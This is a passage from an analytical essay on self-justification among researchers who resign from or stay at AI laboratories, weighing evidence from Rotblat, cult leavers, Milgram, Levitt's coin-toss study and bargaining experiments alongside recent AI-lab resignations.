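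The records from 1944 may be misleading too. A letter saying that Rotblat had left because of his wife would not disprove his later account, because the cover story would have led to such a letter. The cover story was also partly true. His wife had last written to him in December 1939, and he was right to fear for her, because she did not survive the war. In an unpublished article quoted in The Independent's *Sir Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled growing "more and more disillusioned and unhappy" with the work, but also discussing his personal affairs with a friend outside the project. He may have had both moral and personal reasons to leave, kept quiet about the moral ones in 1944, and said little about the personal ones in 1985.

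In his essay, Rotblat admitted that he had "worked out a rationale" for joining and had "convinced" himself that building the bomb was the only way to stop Germany from using one. He ended by saying he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently in a similar war. Someone who only wanted to look good would probably have left out both admissions. The evidence suggests he simplified the story of his exit, but it doesn't show that he invented his moral reasons.

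### Whom leavers meet afterwards

Most leavers have no archive, so researchers have to compare people's accounts with one another. Sociologists did this with former members of new religious movements. Some had simply left, while others had gone through deprogramming, in which relatives hired someone to argue them out of their beliefs, sometimes after seizing them by force.

Trudy Solomon (1981) surveyed former members of the Unification Church (the Moonies). Those who had more contact with deprogrammers and anti-cult groups tended to describe the church more harshly and were more likely to say that it had brainwashed them. James Lewis (1986) found a similar pattern among former members of a range of groups. Hostility was lowest among those who had left on their own without counselling from critics and highest among those whom deprogrammers had forced out.

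People may therefore learn from others how to interpret what happened to them. Someone who was bored and lonely in a movement may come to describe that time as captivity after meeting people who use that word. Something similar could happen to a researcher who leaves an AI laboratory and joins a group of its critics, or who moves to a rival company, where colleagues have their own reasons to think badly of her old employer. The comparison is distant, because a laboratory is not a religion and AI researchers are not kidnapped to make them resign.

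The surveys also can't show that meeting critics caused the harsh accounts. People who had worse experiences may be more likely to seek out critics, and families may be more likely to pay for a deprogrammer when a group seems dangerous. Imagine 100 former members, half of whom the group treated badly. Everyone describes the group accurately. Of the 50 it treated badly, 40 join a network of critics, and of the other 50, only 10 do:

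| | Harsh accounts | Mild accounts | Share harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the network | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Outside the network | 10 | 40 | 20% |

People in the network are four times as likely to give a harsh account, though the network has changed nobody's mind. To find out whether critics influence former members, researchers would need accounts that the members gave before meeting critics, or pairs of members who lived in the same house at the same time and met different people afterwards.

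Some of the harshest accounts have been correct. Deborah Layton escaped from Jonestown, the Peoples Temple settlement in Guyana, in 1978, and swore in an affidavit that June that the group's leader, Jim Jones, was making his followers rehearse mass suicide. More than 900 people died there in November. Before the deaths, an official who knew only the research on former members might have discounted her affidavit because she had fled and was working with the movement's opponents.

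### "I would do it again"

Whistleblowers who have lost their jobs often say that they would do the same again. A sceptic may hear this as self-justification, since the alternative is to admit that they suffered for nothing. But a whistleblower who says yes could mean several things, and a second question would often show which:

| What she may mean | What to ask next |
|---|---|
| It was my duty, whatever came of it | Would you have done it if you had known that nothing would change? |
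| The results were worth what I lost | Which results, and would they have happened anyway? |
| It was a reasonable choice given what I knew | Would you do it knowing what you know now? |
| I don't want to discourage other people | Would you tell a close friend to do it? |

A woman who gives the first answer can admit that she changed nothing, because only the second answer depends on a claim about what the disclosure achieved.

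Surveys of whistleblowers may also miss many of those who regret speaking up. People with regrets have little reason to join a support group or answer a researcher's letter, so those who reply may be unusually sure of their decision. This selection effect could make whistleblowers as a group seem to justify themselves even if none of them had changed their minds. The same would apply to a survey of people who had resigned in protest.

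### Leavers who admit doubt or error

Leavers don't always conclude that they chose correctly. About two months after resigning, Coxon told an audience at Stanford, "I'm not sure I made the right decision in leaving." He said he had not yet ruled out that he would have more impact by staying and researching safety, and that he might go back to a lab, NDTV reported.

This is one man's remark at one event, but it is the opposite of claiming vindication. People rarely say such things so soon after such a public exit, when a critic could quote them. He had not changed his mind about the danger but doubted whether resigning was the best way to reduce it, so the remark is better evidence that he is open-minded about his influence than about AI.

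Four days later, Coxon commented on a slide that had appeared, apparently from Anthropic's presentation to investors. It showed how much less computing power the company needed over time to train a given model, and he said it had been an important factor in his decision to leave, according to Infobae. The line on the slide runs to October 2026, and he resigned in September, so he can't have been reacting to that exact version. He may have meant the progress it shows, which he could have known about from his work on training models.

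He also had a good reason not to mention it earlier. He says he won't break his confidentiality agreement, and he could hardly have discussed such figures before they became public. The figures also fit his original warning about a race to self-improving AI. But people can give a reason more weight after seeing new evidence for it. A private note from September listing his reasons would help show how much this one mattered to him then.

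Daniel Kokotajlo has gone further by publishing predictions that others can check. In April 2025 his group released *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over the following years. In February 2026 he and his colleague Eli Lifland graded its predictions for 2025 and found that events had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In July they revised this to "more like 75%".

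At 65 percent of the pace predicted in the scenario, a year's progress would take about 18 months, and at 75 percent it would take 16. If the pace stayed constant, an event predicted for October 2027, 30 months after the scenario's publication, would happen in early 2029 at the slower pace or in August 2028 at the faster one.

Saying that events are running late resembles the "only early" defence in Tetlock's list, but Kokotajlo and Lifland said how late, so a reader can see the size of the error and check next year whether it has grown. They graded themselves and had to decide how to combine very different kinds of prediction, so an independent grader might arrive at a different figure. Still, someone who cared only about looking right would have done better not to grade the predictions at all.

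The grades are evidence that Kokotajlo is willing to publish his mistakes about the pace of AI, which makes his next forecast more useful. They do not show whether he was right to distrust OpenAI's leaders, since the company could be careful or careless however fast AI develops.

### Checks a reader can apply

The best records to start with are documents written before the person left. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, warned his managers in a memo that if the seals in the rockets' joints failed, the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". The seals failed the following January, and the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart, killing its crew of seven. The memo is evidence that Boisjoly gave the warning, independent of his memory.

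A memo like this is weaker evidence if its author warned about everything. An engineer who sends twenty alarmed messages a year will probably have sent one about whatever eventually breaks, and people will look for that one after the accident, so it helps to ask for the others too. It also helps to ask who wrote a document and for whom. A resignation letter may leave out the real reason because a lawyer advised it or, as in Rotblat's case, because the authorities demanded it, while a message to a friend is often more candid.

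If the leaver has made predictions, readers can check whether she gave dates and said beforehand what would prove her wrong. One success or failure is weak evidence of how well she predicts, but with thirty predictions, readers can check whether about 30 percent of the things she called 30 percent likely came true. She should publish the whole list, because almost anyone can find a few good guesses in years of posts.

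A reader can also separate what a leaver observed from what they infer and predict. Coxon's comments on the slide include all three. He observes that the line gets steeper on a scale where steady exponential growth would look straight, which anyone with the slide can check. He infers that the efficiency of Anthropic's training is improving at an accelerating rate. This is less certain, because the vertical axis has no numbers and, according to a footnote, the points rest on internal approximations and are only illustrative. Omar Khattab of MIT thought the footnote made the chart meaningless, while a former Anthropic employee replied that it was routine legal wording. Coxon predicts that AI is about to take over the work of improving the algorithms, and he wants companies to pause development of the most advanced models next year. The slide doesn't show whether that prediction is right, and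 according to Infobae, Coxon accepted that the chart doesn't strictly imply a runaway improvement driven by software alone.

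## Whether self-justification favours staying or leaving

Someone who stays at a laboratory she thinks dangerous seldom has to explain herself in public, so there is rarely an account to check against records. Leavers may look more prone to self-justification for this reason alone. It is fairer to compare what each would find it comfortable to believe, from before the decision to years afterwards:

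| Stage | Pressure on the stayer | Pressure on the leaver |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Her pay and shares give her a reason to think the work is safe. Staying requires no action, and nearly everyone she works with has stayed. | She is still an employee, so she has the same reasons to think the work is safe. Exhaustion, a grievance or the hope of admiration may pull the other way. |
| At the decision | There may be no single moment of decision. She can still leave next month, and nobody asks why she hasn't. | She gives up money on a particular day, publishes her reasons and can't easily go back. |
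| In the months after | Her shares grow or vest, and her colleagues share her reasons for staying. | Journalists ask her to defend her exit, and many of her new acquaintances are critics of the company. |
| Over years | She has more past work to regret if she concludes that the company is dangerous. Seniority makes leaving harder. | She may have a job that depends on the warning, and she sees less and less of what the company is doing. |

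The pressures in the top row are nearly the same for the person who stays and the person who leaves, because the leaver is also an employee until she goes. Most of these pressures favour staying, and everyone who leaves has overcome them.

### The pull towards staying

Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 shows how much money can be involved. According to The Standard, the company sold $81 billion of shares, the largest such offering ever. Boursorama (2026) reported that most of Coxon's former colleagues had just become multimillionaires. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that competition for staff had already pushed pay for the most sought-after AI researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars.

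These fortunes depend on what investors think of the company. Anthropic's value fell from $1.5 trillion to about $1.27 trillion on the first day of trading. An employee with $10 million of shares at the offer price would have had about $8.5 million at the end of that day. If she couldn't sell for some months, as is common after a company goes public, she would have a personal reason to hope that nobody published anything alarming, and perhaps to think that alarming reports were exaggerated.

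But wealth also makes it easier to leave, because someone who has sold $10 million of shares no longer needs the salary. If many worried employees resign once they can sell, that will suggest money had been keeping them there, though some will be retiring. The flotation shows how large the incentive is, but not whether it has changed what anyone at Anthropic believes.

People also tend to keep things as they are even when no money is at stake. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named this status quo bias in 1988. Levitt's *Heads or Tails* (2020) reports the most relevant experiment on quitting. For about a year from January 2013, Levitt ran a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making a change, and tails meant leaving things alone. He surveyed the participants two and six months later, along with a friend or relative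 if they had named one. He collected 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about whether to quit a job.

People who quit their jobs differ from people who don't, so we learn little about the effect of quitting by comparing their happiness. The coin toss made it possible to separate the effect of changing from these differences, because people who got heads differed from those who got tails only by chance.

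After two months, only half of the people whose coin toss favoured a change had made one, while three-quarters of those whose toss favoured the status quo had kept to it. People had also changed less often than they predicted before the toss. That gap had closed by six months, so they may have been slow to act rather than unwilling.

For important decisions, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, getting heads in a coin toss made people 11 percentage points more likely to change. Levitt estimated that changing made them about 2 points happier on a ten-point scale after six months. If undecided people had weighed their options well, they should have been equally happy on average either way. He concluded that people may be too cautious about major changes.

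His estimate for quitting a job is much less precise. After six months, the coin had made only about 7 percentage points of difference to whether people quit. Levitt's method attributes the whole difference in average happiness between the heads and tails groups to those extra quitters:

effect of quitting = difference in happiness / difference in share who quit ≈ 0.364 / 0.070 = 5.2 points

The division multiplies a small difference, and any chance error in it, by about 14. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 9.7 points. Hesitant employees probably gained by leaving, but we can't tell from the study how much.

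The participants had volunteered to let a coin influence their lives, and Levitt had recruited most of them through social media associated with *Freakonomics*, an economics book he co-wrote. They were mostly young, male and highly educated. They reported their own happiness, and many didn't answer the later survey. They were also making ordinary decisions. A researcher might be much happier after leaving a dangerous laboratory even if they would have done more good by staying, and the experiment didn't measure how much good a decision did.

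One of Levitt's results is closer to self-justification. Across all the decisions he studied, changing had made people no happier after two months (an estimated gain of 0.04 points), but it had made them much more likely to say they had decided correctly. They may have been justifying the change before it had done them any good, or they may have expected benefits later, which do seem to have come for the important decisions.

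Levitt checked whether people who made important changes were deceiving themselves about their happiness. After six months, they rated themselves 1.3 points happier than people who hadn't made a change, and their friends' ratings showed a gap of 1.4 points. So they don't seem to have been exaggerating, unless they had misled their friends too. But Levitt didn't ask the friends whether the decision had been right, which he regrets. Someone who leaves has more reason to adjust her belief that the decision was right than her report of how happy she is.

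Someone may also stay because she has already put so much into the work, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. In a role-playing experiment that Barry Staw published in 1976, business students put the most money into a failing part of a company when they had chosen to invest in it themselves. An engineer who has talked three friends into joining her laboratory might find it hard to conclude that nobody should work there. Leavers can escalate too, by staking more and more of their reputation on the warning they resigned over.

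Neither tendency is a false belief. A researcher could admit that she stays out of habit, or because she has already given the place six years. But those are embarrassing reasons for working on something she thinks could kill people, and she would probably prefer to believe that she is doing some good there. The pull towards staying also affects people who leave, because it raises the estimate of danger needed to make them go, and so raises the average error in leavers' estimates.

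### How people explain staying and leaving afterwards

Stanley Milgram recorded explanations from both people who obeyed and people who refused in his obedience experiments at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. Each participant was told to give what he believed were increasingly severe electric shocks to another person, who protested and asked to be released. The shocks were fake. Milgram interviewed the participants minutes after they finished.

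*Normalizing trust* (Hollander and Turowetz, 2017) studied these recordings. *Explaining Milgram*, their later article for students, describes 91 interviews in which participants explained their behaviour, 46 with people who had obeyed to the end and 45 with people who had stopped. Of the obedient participants, 72 percent said the other person was not really being harmed, 59 percent that they were following instructions, and 24 percent that the research was important. Many gave more than one reason. One told the experimenter that if things had been that serious, the experimenter would have stopped him.

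An employee who assumes that her managers would halt a project if it were dangerous reasons the same way. She may be right, but her managers may be assuming that the engineers would warn them.

People who defied the experimenter often gave moral reasons. According to PsyPost (2016), some invoked the Golden Rule and said that if they were the one receiving the shocks, they would want the experiment to stop. Others thought the man receiving the shocks should decide. Like George's refusal to work on chemical weapons, these reasons don't depend on how much harm the person believes is being done. The most common reason for continuing did rest on a belief about how harmful the shocks were, so stayers may have more need to adjust their beliefs about the harm.

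The obedient participants were correct, however, since nobody was receiving shocks. Some may have suspected this at the time, while others may have thought of it only when they had to explain themselves, and we can't tell which from the interviews. Turowetz and Hollander think participants dealt with a confusing situation by assuming it was normal, and don't treat the explanation as a mere excuse. In *A truth that does not always speak its name*, Haslam and Reicher (2018) argue that the same interviews support their theory that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and his science.

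Participants' explanations may also have changed with time. Milgram surveyed them in the following weeks and months, after telling them the study's real purpose. The Psychologist reports that the most striking feature of the answers was how happy and privileged people felt to have taken part in important science. Only about a quarter of the obedient participants in the recordings had mentioned the research's importance. The two sets of answers aren't strictly comparable, because the questions differed and people could ignore the survey. But an employee's explanation for staying might likewise become nobler after the company tells her how much her work mattered.

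Some participants who eventually refused had also continued for a while after the first protests, and the interviews include their explanations for continuing. Most people who resign in protest are in a similar position. Someone who resigns after three years has to justify those years as well as the exit, and the worse she makes the laboratory sound, the worse her own time there looks. This should limit how far self-justification pushes her towards condemning the laboratory. She could avoid the problem by believing that it was careful when she joined and became reckless later. That may be true, but because the belief is convenient, it is worth checking against what she wrote in her first year.

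Research on ordinary job changes suggests that satisfaction with a move can fade. Boswell, Boudreau and Tichy (2005) followed managers who changed jobs voluntarily, whom Chadi and Hetschko (2014) describe as several hundred senior managers in the United States. The managers' job satisfaction was low before the move, rose immediately after it and then declined, which Boswell and colleagues call the honeymoon and the hangover. People tend to quit when they are unhappiest, so the managers' satisfaction might have recovered somewhat even if they had stayed. But that recovery wouldn't explain the later decline, so the new job probably looked better at first than it did once they knew it well.

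If people who resign in protest go through something similar, they will be most pleased with their decision in the first few months, when journalists are also most likely to interview them. They might express more regret if asked again two years later. This is a distant comparison, since the study was about managers' satisfaction with their jobs. A protest resigner may have no new job to enjoy, and she could tire of her new life without changing her mind about the danger.

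Coxon's remarks in November don't show a clear trend either. At Stanford, he said that he might have had more impact by staying to research safety. Ten days later, he told AFP that there was not enough time for safety research and that only political action would slow the companies down. If that is right, he lost less by leaving than he had feared. But he also said that he would ideally like to do safety research. These remarks are compatible, because he could be unsure whether he chose correctly and still have a view about what would work best now.

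### One large decision and many small ones

Someone who resigns has to justify one conspicuous act, while someone who stays has to justify a long series of small ones, such as starting the next project or approving another test. Most of these are reversible, and hardly anyone notices them.

This may make the stayer's bias worse. Suppose a researcher decides on joining a laboratory that she will resign if the yearly risk of a serious accident reaches 10 percent. The risk is then 2 percent. Every three months the company makes a change that adds 0.8 percentage points, and she asks herself whether that change is worth resigning over. It never is. After three years the risk is

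2 + (12 × 0.8) = 11.6 percent,

which is above her limit, but she can't point to any one decision that was clearly wrong. Milgram's participants were in a similar situation, because the shocks increased by only 15 volts at a time. Anyone who refused to give the next one had to wonder why he had given the last.

The stayer's reasons also get less scrutiny, which matters if Kunda was right that the need for a plausible justification limits motivated reasoning. A leaver who publishes her reasons can hear from thousands of people who think she is wrong, and Coxon had to answer questions about his shares in front of an audience. A stayer mostly discusses her reasons with colleagues who have made the same choice, and she could go years without meeting anyone who understands the work and thinks she should quit.

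However, the psychology of choice gives some grounds for expecting more self-justification from people who leave than from people who stay. A researcher who could resign next month is like the students in Gilbert and Ebert's study who could still swap their prints, so she should remain more open to doubts than someone who has resigned publicly and can't easily return. Going to work on a given day is also a smaller decision than resigning, so it leaves less to justify.

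So a leaver's view of her decision may shift more in the first weeks, while a stayer's estimate of the danger may drift slowly for as long as she remains. No experiment has compared the two. The stayers' drift seems more likely to do the greater harm overall, because far more people stay than leave, and the people who stay build the technology. But this doesn't show that the typical stayer is more biased than the typical leaver.

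Stayers and leavers also both need beliefs about their influence. A stayer will find it easier to continue if she thinks she is changing the company, and sometimes she is. Curi reports that OpenAI recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California, and that researchers and other employees say they helped push the company away from resisting regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

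But a company spokesperson told Curi that what the company sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policies. Other people close to the AI companies said that executives were adapting to a political backlash. The employees may be right about their influence, or they may be claiming credit for something that would have happened anyway, as someone who resigned might when a law later passes. They could test this by writing down what they expect to change in the next year, and what they would expect to change if they all kept quiet.

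### Fresh evidence and old evidence

One argument for staying is that stayers keep seeing what happens inside, while a leaver's knowledge starts to go out of date as soon as she leaves. For example, in November Coxon accused Anthropic of planning to begin recursive self-improvement (AI systems building more capable successors) as early as 2027. He had left in September, so unless he has learned more since then, he can't know whether the plan has changed.

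How much this matters depends on how fast laboratories change and how far stayers deceive themselves. In an invented example, a laboratory is either careful or careless, and each month there is a 3 percent chance that it switches from one to the other. A leaver correctly judges it careless on the day she resigns and never revises her opinion. The chance that she is still right n months later is

1/2 + 1/2 × 0.94ⁿ.

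Every month, her former colleague sees how the laboratory is working. When it is careful, he recognises this, but in half of the months when it is careless, he talks himself into thinking it is careful.

| Months since the leaver resigned | Chance that the leaver is right | Chance that the stayer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 6 | 84% | 58% |
| 12 | 74% | 63% |
| 18 | 66% | 67% |
| 24 | 61% | 69% |
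| 36 | 55% | 72% |

An outsider should trust the leaver more for about the first year and a half and the stayer more after that, even though the stayer fools himself badly. If he missed only a quarter of the carelessness, he would become the more reliable witness after about eight months. If the laboratory hardly ever changed, the leaver would remain more reliable for many years.

The stayer in this example never gets better at noticing carelessness. He becomes right more often than she is only because the laboratory becomes more likely to be careful, which he tends to think anyway. Her mistakes are false alarms, while his are false reassurances. If overlooking a danger would be much worse than a false alarm, an outsider might sensibly keep acting on her warning even after he is right more often. If he ever says that the laboratory is careless, the outsider should believe him, because in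 this example he never says so wrongly.

In practice, people who leave can update their opinions by talking to former colleagues and reading what the company publishes, and they may hear criticism that nobody inside would voice. People who stay don't see everything either, especially at a large company that restricts who can read what. But new evidence helps only people who are willing to accept it. Milgram's participants could hear the protests, and most of those who obeyed still said that no harm was being done.

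### Assigning the sides at random

Surveys of leavers and stayers can't easily show which group is more biased, because people chose whether to leave. The same problem affects research on lawyers. Spamann (2024) notes that practising lawyers' predictions about their own cases lean towards their clients, but that lawyers also choose which side to work for. Some may represent injured people because they already thought such people should win.

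Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues avoided this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) by assigning people to sides at random. Autor describes the procedure in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). Participants worked in pairs on a case in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real dispute in Texas. Each then guessed the award made by a judge who had read the same material, with a bonus for coming within $5,000. They had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and paid legal fees for every five minutes that passed without one.

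Some participants learned which side they were on before reading the testimony, while others learned it only after reading everything and making their guesses. If people become biased by reading with one side's interests in mind, the bias should appear mainly among those who knew their side first. Babcock and colleagues found that pairs who knew their sides first were more likely to end in deadlock. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and got largely similar results.

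The bias can be large even when the stakes are small. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, report that across their earlier experiments, people playing the motorcyclist expected the judge to award almost twice as much as people playing the driver did. They then tried to reduce the bias among 98 business students, by asking half the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating:

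| | Usual procedure | After listing weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two sides' guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs who failed to settle | 35% | 4% |

Telling people about the bias had not helped in their earlier work. Participants expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. Accusing a stayer or a leaver of self-deception may therefore achieve little, while asking her to write down the best case against her own choice might do more.

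A version for insiders would need a third group with no side, because a gap between the two sides would show that at least one was biased, but not which. Suppose engineers read a safety file from an old project and estimate the chance that independent reviewers later found a serious fault. Those with no role say 30 percent, those who imagine having stayed on the project say 20, and those who imagine having resigned from it say 35. The stayers' estimate would then be twice as far from the neutral one as the leavers' estimate. The engineers would also have to estimate how much a worried employee could have changed, since that belief matters as much to the choice as the danger does.

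Such an experiment could show whether taking a side distorts how people read the evidence, but it couldn't reproduce the effects of losing a career or working somewhere for ten years. Levitt's method would get closer, because a researcher could offer a coin toss to undecided insiders and then track their beliefs. But if the coin again changed the decisions of only 7 percent, and leaving shifted beliefs by half a standard deviation, the study would need about 25,000 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. AI laboratories have far fewer undecided researchers than that, and encouraging people to give up their jobs for an experiment would be hard to defend.

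Researchers may find it more practical to compare people whose circumstances differ almost by chance. Because of Anthropic's six-month vesting rule, two people hired a few weeks apart could do the same work and see the same evidence while only one had shares to lose by resigning at once. Researchers could ask both in an anonymous survey how dangerous they think the work is. If people with an approaching vesting date consistently gave lower estimates of the danger than otherwise similar colleagues whose shares had just vested, this would suggest that money was affecting their beliefs. The researchers would have to keep individual answers from the employer and survey enough people to distinguish a real difference from noise.

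A similar comparison might be possible for leavers, based on publicity. A resignation post may get little attention because a war or an election dominates the news that day, regardless of how good its argument is. If leavers whose posts happened to become famous grew more certain over the following year than those whose posts went unnoticed, publicity would be a likely cause. Too few people have publicly resigned from AI laboratories so far to make this comparison.
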